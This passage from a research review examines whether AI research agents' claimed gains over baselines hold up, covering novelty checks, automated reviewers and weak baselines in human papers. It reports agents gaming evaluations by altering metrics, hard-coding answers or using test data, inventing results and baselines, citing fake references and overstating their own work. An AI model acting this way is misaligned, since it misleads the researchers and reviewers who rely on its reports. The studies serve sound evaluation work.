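The results for individual agents are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the baseline on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, which would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 times. Its average gain was 10.4 per cent, but two benchmarks account for more than half of the total gain, and the median was 5.6 per cent. Codex with GPT-5.4 beat the baseline on 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 4.4 per cent.

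The restricted access to test data probably mattered a great deal. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks and let it report its own scores. It gamed the evaluation on five of them by reporting only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose its model, altering the metric or writing answers directly into the code. In the main experiment, the auditing agents found no such behaviour. They had recognized every known case of cheating from the pilot, but Zhong and colleagues say they may have missed subtler distortions.

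*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, by Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) of Princeton University, reports an even higher success rate. Their system, Scientist World, uses agents to turn published AI papers into research tasks. The agents reproduce each paper's method, and the score they get becomes the one to beat. The researchers have built 1,000 such tasks and tested the leading models on ten that needed little computing power. Agents that started from the paper's method beat it in 84 per cent of attempts. Those given only the problem beat it in 74 per cent.

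Half of every evaluation was hidden from the agents, which makes it harder to win by overfitting to the visible scores. This does not remove the problem, because the final score averages the visible and hidden halves, and a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Hours of computing and numbers of steps explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in scores, which is some evidence that agents did not win mainly by making more attempts. But the number of steps is only a rough stand-in for the number of results an agent could choose from.

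The 74 per cent contrasts with the result in InnovationEval, where agents starting from a problem fell far short of the human method, but the tasks were very different. Lu, Konan and Liu chose papers that took few resources to reproduce and let the system shrink the experiments further. The average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments. Although the task files did not reveal the solution, some models may also have been trained on the original papers, as GPT-6 Astra probably had been on those in InnovationEval.

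Neither Agent4Sci nor Scientist World was designed to compare what the agents wrote about their methods with these measured gains. The two tests show that a margin reported by an agent can be largely real, but not that agents report margins accurately when they control the evaluation and write the paper. The Agent4Sci pilot suggests that they often would not.

### Improvements the baseline could have had too

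A gain that holds up on new data can still come from a weak baseline. This can happen in Scientist World because the original settings may no longer be the best ones when an experiment is scaled down, so an agent can beat the reproduced method just by adjusting them. No person checked any of the tasks. The reproduced method closely matched the paper's results in 99 per cent of them, so most were probably not badly broken, but better tuning could still improve a correctly reproduced method.

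In Agent4Sci, most of the gains came from familiar engineering. Zhong and colleagues analysed the logs of three agents. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy for all three, and changing the model's architecture came second for Claude Opus and Gemini. The agents sometimes mistook this work for invention. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough.

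The second-largest gain, 46.4 per cent on a benchmark of Mars images, owed much to replacing one existing object detector with another. On the cone-finding part of the task, Claude Opus replaced RetinaNet, published in 2017, with Faster R-CNN, published in 2015, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The improvement is real and useful for finding cones on Mars, but an existing method could already do much better than the published best. A paper that credited this gain to a new technique would be wrong, because the gain came from a baseline shortfall.

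The largest gain, on a benchmark for predicting the flow of power through electricity grids, is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus cut the error by 64.4 per cent, mainly by adding a form of the evaluation measure to the training objective and adjusting the training settings. Zhong and colleagues then instructed the agent to read the literature, place little value on mere tuning and review its own creativity every hour. The agent now recognized that the measure follows from the physical laws of circuits and needs no labelled examples. It rebuilt the training around this fact, and the reduction in error rose to 91 per cent. Across all the benchmarks, the extra instructions raised Opus's average gain from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent. The researchers had written them after studying failures on the same benchmarks, so the effect may be smaller on others.

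Adjusting a single number can produce most of a gain. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, with each solution measured over 200 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat the previous record holder's method. Most of their gain came from a change that anyone could have made to the baseline. They cut the training schedule, which had some padding, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75.

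Contest organizers can limit inflated comparisons by tuning and re-testing the baseline themselves. For its version of the nanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect started agents from a baseline that people had already tuned. The public leaderboard lists this baseline at 3,250 training steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the company's own check, so the company used 3,290 as the number to beat. Using the leaderboard figure would have compared the agents' results with a score obtained under a different standard.

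#### Adding one sentence to the baseline

Zeng and colleagues directly tested how much a baseline lacks. They took the largest reported gains from automatic agent improvement, 10 to 40 points, and read the often long instructions that the process had produced. They then picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that rule to the original agent.

This one sentence recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain in the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points. It was typically an instruction to answer in the only format that the grading program accepted. The original agent had been losing points for correct answers in the wrong format.

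The test shows that the gain required almost nothing in the finished instructions beyond the rule. It does not show that a person would have found the rule without the search, because the researchers chose it after seeing those instructions. A reviewer of a research agent's paper could ask for the same test, in which the baseline is given the smallest and least interesting part of the new method, to see how much of the margin remains.

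Zeng and colleagues also repaired the evaluations, either by restoring the official version or grading answers by their meaning. The same improved agents then beat the original ones by a median of 0.8 points, down from 17.6. The drop was partly because the original agent now did so well on several benchmarks that there was little left to improve. When they ran the improvement process again on four of the repaired benchmarks, they did not see the large gains again.

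## Expert checks of claimed novelty

A baseline can also fall short because the agent doesn't know that a better method exists. Suppose a known technique scores three points higher than an older, standard method. An agent reinvents the technique, calls it new and compares it only with the standard method, tuning both carefully and averaging over many seeds. It reports a three-point margin, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get about the same result. But the whole margin is baseline shortfall, because the agent has gained nothing over the best existing method. More tuning or more seeds won't reveal this, so someone has to find the earlier paper.

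Agents usually check novelty as the first AI Scientist did, by searching abstracts for keywords and then having a language model judge whether the idea is new. The search may miss the closest paper, and the model may mistake a small change to a known method for a new idea. Missing a paper can only make an idea look more novel than it is. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that one check of this kind removed only about 1 per cent of the proposals.

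### Looking for the source of each idea

Experts who rate novelty normally assume that the author has not copied anything. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume instead that each idea was copied, and to look for its source. The experts examined 50 research documents written by language models. Forty came from one agent, whose ideas other experts had rated as more novel than those of human researchers. Its instructions were not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved.

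When an expert found a match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors to check it. These checks confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) either matched an earlier method step for step or borrowed heavily from existing work, without acknowledging the source. The figure rises to 36 per cent if unconfirmed claims are included. One example is DualDiff, a paper on diffusion models by the first AI Scientist. The system did not find the closest earlier method in 20 rounds of literature search, so it could not have chosen it as a baseline.

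The 24 per cent figure comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 38 per cent. The first author, who counts as one of the 13 experts, had also examined ten published examples before the main study and flagged six of them. If the original authors confirmed all six, only six of the other 40 documents, or 15 per cent, were confirmed cases. The experts could also choose the three documents out of five closest to their own field, which probably helped them recognize sources.

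A referee objected that people who are told to presume copying will see it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi replied that a programmer who expects bugs also finds more of them, and that others can confirm each one. The confirmations make the result more credible, though the researchers who gave them may be quick to see their own work in someone else's paper.

### Why the search matters more than the verdict

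To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model plagiarize published ideas, so that they knew each source. A language model given the source paper detected the plagiarism with 89 per cent accuracy. When it had to find the paper through a search engine, accuracy fell to between 51 and 69 per cent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an AI system for searching the literature, detected none of the copies.

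Current models show the same pattern. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a question that a published paper answers. In some runs the model received that paper and others on the topic. In other runs it received only the others and could not search, much like an agent whose search has missed the key paper. A separate test checked whether the model could name the missing paper from memory.

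| The paper that answers the question | GPT-6 Astra says "already studied" | Claude Sonnet 5.5 says "already studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 100% | 98% |
| Missing, but the model can name it | 92% | 68% |
| Missing, and the model cannot name it | 21% | 25% |

The last row covers only 14 questions for Astra and 12 for Sonnet, but the drop is very large. A strong model that has neither found nor recalled the earlier work will usually label an old question as new. More capable models recall more papers, which helps with older literature but not with papers published after their training.

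Searching has also improved since 2024. The six models that Zyskind tested were right about 89 to 99 per cent of the time when they could search the web, with studied and open questions weighted equally. This may be easier than checking an agent's idea, because Zyskind built the studied questions from published papers. An agent that has reinvented a method describes it in its own words, so its search terms may not match those in the original paper.

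Models can also understate novelty. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes or no on 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, it correctly judged 98 per cent to be unstudied. In an ordinary answer to a researcher, it said so plainly only 8 per cent of the time. Usually it said the question was open but that related work had already answered most of it. So language models do not generally exaggerate novelty. But an agent's internal check usually requires a verdict, which makes it closer to the yes-or-no question, where the main danger is overlooking an earlier paper.

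### The same ideas before and after the experiments

The agent that produced most of Gupta and Pruthi's documents owed its reputation to a study in which experts read only the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out those ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code.

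| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored 0.87 points higher than the human ideas on novelty and 1.17 points higher on effectiveness. Afterwards, they scored 0.17 and 0.66 points lower. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The final differences are not significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

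The change in effectiveness scores makes sense because reviewers could now see results instead of guessing. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since the methods were the same. Reviewers may have recognized familiar techniques once they saw them in code. They may also have marked disappointing papers down on every measure, and Si and colleagues found that the overall score was closely correlated with the others. Either way, a high novelty score for a written idea partly reflects how the idea sounds.

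Missing baselines also went almost unnoticed until the experiments were done. One reviewer of a finished AI project complained that it compared the method "only with the simplest baselines". Human researchers had run that comparison and were free to add stronger baselines, so the agent was not solely to blame. Someone who reads only a proposal, or a model that screens a list of ideas, is unlikely to check for missing baselines.

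All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the agent used a 2024 model. The study is therefore better evidence of how people judge unexecuted ideas than of how good current agents' ideas are.

### How reliable are automatic novelty scores?

Developers often let a language model score the novelty of their agent's ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared such scores with expert opinion. They reconstructed the research questions behind 746 well-cited computer-science papers, gave models the earlier work that had inspired each paper, and asked them to propose five questions. For 50 cases, two experts and two language models judged whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

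| Judge | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

GPT-5.5's 82 per cent win rate could come from a strong bias towards machine-written questions, but it could also come from selection. Gemini scored all six questions together, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five beat the paper's single question. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six, or 83 per cent of the time. Selection does not explain why the experts mostly chose the paper's question over the best of the five. Gemini agreed with one expert in only 22 per cent of cases and with the other in only 40 per cent.

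The experts agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, so they are not a precise standard either. They said many of the generated questions were narrow and too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about this closeness, both language models rated the paper's question as less tied to its sources than the generated one in more than 80 per cent of cases. The models could therefore detect the weakness, but their novelty judgements did not reflect it.

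Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a model's verdict on novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) had six models compare ideas from highly rated conference papers with ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 56 per cent of the pairs, so at least one of its verdicts on each of those pairs was wrong.

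Giving the judges related papers to read helped only some of them. In one case a model correctly labeled a combination of two concepts as novel, then reversed the label when given a separate paper on each concept. Sternlicht and colleagues tested two purpose-built novelty checkers, one from the second AI Scientist and another that retrieves and ranks related papers. A single inexpensive prompt to the same language model beat both by 8 to 29 points out of 100 on a version of the F1 score.

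Models may judge novelty poorly partly because of the question they are asked. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that no tested model correctly gave an idea the lowest of five novelty grades, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a bias towards the middle of the scale. When Zyskind asked models for such grades, the grades separated studied questions from open ones little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52. Asking the same models for the probability that someone had already studied the question gave an AUROC of 0.84. Asking for this probability is also more useful for choosing baselines, particularly if the model must name the earlier paper.

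### Have newer agents improved?

Nobody seems to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's search for sources using the agents of 2026. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) asked six experts to rate five proposals from workflows modelled on newer systems, such as the second AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist. The best two averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-step workflows copy less, but they did not look for sources, and the agent that Gupta and Pruthi examined had also earned high novelty ratings.

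Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 of the generated ideas with human ones, without knowing which was which. The professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel. The test was demanding because the best automatic judge had got 25 of the pairs wrong, and the human ideas came from papers in the top tenth of their field by review score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written its ideas in one step without access to the literature, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search and revise.

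### Human papers rework old ideas too

Human researchers also overlook earlier work and rename known methods, so a rate of 24 per cent means little without a human rate to compare it with. Gupta and Pruthi included no human papers in their expert study. After a referee objected, they checked the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers had raised concerns of similar severity about 0.8 to 6.3 per cent of the papers, depending on the conference. But nobody had told those reviewers to presume copying, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that experts miss it without that instruction, so the true human rate could be much higher.

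Three of the other studies had a human comparison group. Si and colleagues had the fairest one. Experts wrote ideas for the study, and ideas were randomly assigned to the people who carried them out, but the reviewers did not search for sources. Sinhahajari and colleagues used questions from well-cited papers, and Sternlicht and colleagues used ideas from top-rated papers, so both compared the models with some of the best human work rather than the average paper. It is still unknown whether agents rework old ideas more often than people do.

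The accuracy of the reported margin depends less on who had the idea first than on whether the paper compares the new version with the old one. A paper that reuses a known method, cites it and includes it as a baseline gives readers an accurate margin. A fair test would give experts a mixture of human and agent papers, ask them to search equally hard for the source of each paper's idea, and record whether that source appears among the baselines.

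## What human and automated reviewers catch

Most papers get peer review but no integrity audit or expert search for earlier work. In peer review, a few researchers read the manuscript and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Developers of research agents have also automated this step, and they use the scores to compare systems and choose which papers to keep. If reviewers overlook weak baselines, choosing by score may favour papers that have them, because a weak baseline makes the reported margin larger.

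### A workshop paper with no margin to inflate

In 2025 the developers of the second AI Scientist submitted three of its papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45 per cent. The developers had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded, so the organizers skipped the final stage of review, where they could still have rejected the paper, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025).

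The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. It accepted one of the three papers, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. The developers had picked those three from a larger number.

The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had tried to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts by penalizing large changes in the network's internal representation from one step of a sequence to the next. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not help and sometimes hurt performance. The workshop encouraged negative results, and its reviewers liked this one, though they complained that the paper hardly explained why the penalty should have worked.

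The developers, Yamada and colleagues, then reviewed the paper themselves. They reported that it did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, that some figure captions were inaccurate, and that the training and test data might overlap. If they did, the test partly measured memorization and could have hidden a real benefit. In one of the three papers, the system credited the long short-term memory (LSTM) network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The developers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

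A careful reader could have caught the problems with the captions and the vague description, but would have needed the data to confirm the overlap. The test also provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch weak baselines, because a paper that reports no improvement has no margin to inflate.

### An automated reviewer that accepts too much

In their *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues describe the Automated Reviewer, which they built to score papers in bulk. A language model writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS conference guidelines. It then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviews, and decides whether to accept the paper.

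Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's own on papers from 2017 to 2024, and on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. They measured agreement by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2

Random guessing scores about 50 per cent. The human figures come from a NeurIPS 2021 experiment on how well reviewers agreed with one another.

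| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer have nearly equal balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. Human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that other people accepted, while the Automated Reviewer would accept about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Part of the difference comes from how strict each reviewer is, since a stricter reviewer wrongly rejects more papers and wrongly accepts fewer.

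For filtering agents' papers, accepting bad ones is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. Suppose 10 of 100 agent papers deserve acceptance and the error rates carry over to them. At its 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones. Human reviewers would accept about 5 good ones and 15 bad ones.

Agreement with conference decisions is also a limited test of an automated reviewer. The people who decided worked mainly from manuscripts, so a model can match their decisions by recognizing what an acceptable paper looks like. Lu and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's scores rose with newer models and with more experiments per paper. More experiments may produce better research, but they also give the agent more results to choose from, and a higher score could reflect either. In Jr. AI Scientist, invented ablation studies also raised the review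 score.

### The same papers with and without the code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (K2.5). The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, scored the 117 manuscripts without seeing any code. On its ten-point scale, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42).

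This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool barely separates good human-written papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored ICLR's accepted papers 1.52 points higher than its rejected papers, but the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. It recommended accepting 52 per cent of the rejected papers, the same share as the Automated Reviewer did for 2025.

The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and result files. Their instructions were to compare every number in the tables with the results and to check whether the methods had used the same data and compute. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's.

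Zhang and colleagues changed the reviewer along with the evidence, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to access to the code alone. With the files available, Codex gave the papers an average of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. The manuscript-only tool averaged 4.9, so if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, access to the code would have seemed to raise the scores. A better test would have the same model review each paper twice, once with the files and once without.

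The manuscript-only tool scored Claude Code's papers half a point above Codex's. Among the reviewers that also had the files, Claude Code and Kimi Code gave about the same gap, but Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's. This may be favouritism, but Codex may also have given the files more weight, since people who checked them found its papers by far the most accurate.

For these checks, two members of the research team examined each paper together with its files.

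| Share of papers with the flaw | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

A reviewer needs the files to find the contradictions, and usually needs the original plan to notice that the agent dropped a baseline. The manuscript alone is often enough to tell that a study used one small dataset or a single seed. A reviewer can also spot outdated baselines there, since all three agents tended to compare their methods with older ones even when their related-work sections mentioned newer ones.

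Zhang and colleagues describe several faulty papers in detail. Four of them show how unevenly the AI reviewers used the files:

| Topic of the paper | What people found | Score from manuscript alone | Average score with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an image model to new data | The code generated "results" around preset numbers | 4.40 | 2.67 |
| Scheduling tasks on processors | The agent reported baselines it never ran | 4.40 | 3.33 |
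| Order of steps in a compiler | The paper claimed 87 test programs, the files supported 20 | 5.60 | 5.33 |
| Interactions between data-cleaning steps | The paper neither cited nor tested the closest earlier method | 5.60 | 5.33 |

The reviewers marked down the two papers with invented results but hardly penalized the exaggerated number of test programs or the missing baseline. Only one of the 117 papers scored higher than the two with an exaggerated count or a missing baseline. Code and logs do not help much in spotting a missing baseline, since they contain no trace of a method the agent never considered.

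The agents had also reviewed and revised their own work before submitting it. The scores Kimi Code gave its own experiments rose in 91 per cent of revision rounds and never fell, but more than three quarters of its finished papers contradicted their files.

### Reviewers that agree with each other

Developers sometimes use several models as reviewers and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score 75 papers from five research systems from 1 to 5. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two reviewers put the papers in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between Gemini and Claude was 0.91, but GPT-5.4's correlation with each of them was only about 0.32.

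The correlation of 0.91 comes almost entirely from the easy distinction between 15 papers by a system called FARS and 60 papers by four other systems. Claude gave all 60 the lowest possible score, and Gemini gave it to 59. Among the FARS papers, where the scores did vary, the published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.17, so the two models' scores showed little agreement on which of these papers were better. For example, Gemini gave one of them a 1 and Claude gave it a 3.

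FARS leads partly because the baselines were weak. FARS had written the research proposals and had access to 160 graphics processors. The competing systems ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For both versions of the AI Scientist, a language model also merged three papers into one before review.

Automated evaluators that agree with each other may still disagree with experts. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports weak agreement between automated evaluators and 6,749 scientists who rated machine-generated ideas that were based on the scientists' own papers. The ideas came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the result may not apply to machine learning.

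### Referees that run the code

The largest experiment with agents as reviewers is reported in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on November 19, 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

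The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected themselves before their studies came out, making 32 corrections in total. The incentives may have helped, because negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones. Only 22.6 per cent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

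One laboratory founded a journal with agents as editor and referees. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore of little use to an editor trying to tell the faulty drafts from the corrected ones.

Reading the code worked much better. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor inspected the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent and the result was no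 longer significant.

Criticism based on the text can still be useful if somebody tests it. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. A study's main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. Maier cites scores from two Gemini models, which read only the text of 202 agent studies and matched human preprints and rated the agents' experimental rigour about two points higher out of ten. But all 21 text-only judges tested in the same project failed a simple check with scrambled text, and the overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the papers sounded rigorous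 than that the experiments were rigorous.

The project offers little evidence on inflated margins because the agents seldom claimed to outperform other methods. Of their 125 core studies on continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, only 11 per cent proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline.

### What a manuscript shows about baseline tuning

A reviewer can see from a manuscript which baselines it uses, how old they are and how many seeds it reports. The reviewer can also look up a baseline's published score, if there is one, which would have exposed Trehan and Chopra's faulty Dreamer baseline. But if the manuscript says that both methods received equal tuning, the reviewer can't tell from the text whether that is true. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a classifier given only the paper did little better than guessing.

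Suppose a paper reports 82 per cent accuracy for its new method and 80 per cent for the baseline, each averaged over five new seeds. The agent tried 40 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, but the paper says only that both were tuned. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript sees a steady two-point lead with small error bars. A reviewer who also has complete logs can count the settings and see that the comparison was unequal, but can't tell how much this affected the lead, because nobody has run the other 39 settings for the baseline. Running them might raise its score to 80.2 per cent, or to 82.5 per cent, which would eliminate the lead.

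*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors submit their code, configurations and baseline implementations, and that the conference generate the text reviewers read, along with a "baseline fairness report". If the agent logged every run, the report could automatically flag a paper that tried 40 settings for the new method and one for the baseline. To find out how much better the baseline could have done, someone would still have to tune it. That could take as much computing as tuning the new method did, and the agents' journal spent less than four cents per review.

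## Weak baselines in papers written by people

Tuning a competing method is slow and thankless for people too, and the agents' record is hard to judge without knowing how often human authors skip it. Nobody has measured this across all of machine learning, but researchers in several fields have surveyed their own literature. Some also tuned or replaced the baselines to see how much of the claimed gain remained.

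### Faster solvers for fluid equations

Engineers simulate flowing air or water with numerical solvers, programs that approximate solutions to the governing equations. Many papers claim that a neural network can do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every such paper on fluid-related equations up to April 2023. They searched the publication lists of authors they knew in the area and all papers citing two key works. Of the 82 papers that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's, 76 claimed that the network was faster.

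A fair comparison had to follow two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver runs much faster on a coarser grid, so a fast but inaccurate network should be compared with an equally inaccurate solver. The second was to use a solver that is efficient for the equation. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt and still found that 60 of the 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule. Of those 60, 35 broke only the first, by running an efficient solver far more accurately than the comparison required.

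McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard solver beat the network in seven. Six of the ten show the range of outcomes:

| Claim for the neural network | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster (two papers) | 7 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
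| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The seven-in-ten figure comes from a sample of mostly highly cited papers on simple problems, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. Papers in the sample with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains, which suggests that larger claimed gains are less trustworthy.

The rate is probably lower in some neighbouring fields. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, studied programs that decide where to place material in a structure to make it stiff or conduct heat well. In their random sample of 57 articles, 28 claimed a speed-up. Language models judged that 8 of the 28 (29 per cent) gave no evidence that the designs were equally good, and Yang and Wang raised the count to 11 (39 per cent) after reviewing the verdicts. Among the fluid papers, the share was a little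 over half under nearly the same rule.

Yang and Wang also re-examined one reported speed-up. The published timings implied that a diffusion model called OAT was 134 times as fast as the classical method. When both ran on the same computer with their original code, OAT was 79 times as fast. The ratio fell to 19 when Yang and Wang used an efficient version of the same classical algorithm, and to 3.5 when they also stopped that algorithm as soon as its design was as good as OAT's. They chose this stopping point after seeing the results, which favours the classical method. OAT was still faster, but most of its reported advantage came from how the comparison was set up.

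### Recommender systems, twice

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) used a more direct test than grading other people's baselines. They added simple methods of their own, tuned them, and checked whether the new method still performed better.

"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) examined 18 papers from four conference series, published from 2015 to 2018, that used deep learning to recommend items such as films or articles. Seven could be reproduced with the original code and data. Each new method was run with the settings its paper reported as best, and each simple method was given 35 trials to find good settings. The simple methods often beat six of the seven new ones. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items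 to everybody beat every other method, including the neural network being tested.

Two of the papers had also used test results to decide how long to train, much as the agents in Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's experiment used test scores to choose between experiments.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible methods. The warning seems to have had little effect. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) repeated the test on models meant to infer what a user currently wants. They narrowed 88 articles to 13 recent ones from leading venues and got the code for five to run. Each of the five models was less accurate than at least one tuned traditional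 method, although one of the five did well on the novelty and variety of its suggestions.

These samples are small and include only papers with working code. Authors who don't share code may be more careless, or they may work for companies that forbid sharing it. Shehzad and colleagues cite another study in which complex models beat well-tuned traditional ones, so the result doesn't hold for every kind of recommender.

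### A survey of 885 papers

The largest recent survey covers graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules or linked web pages. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1 per cent of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than an earlier paper had reported for the same method on the same dataset.

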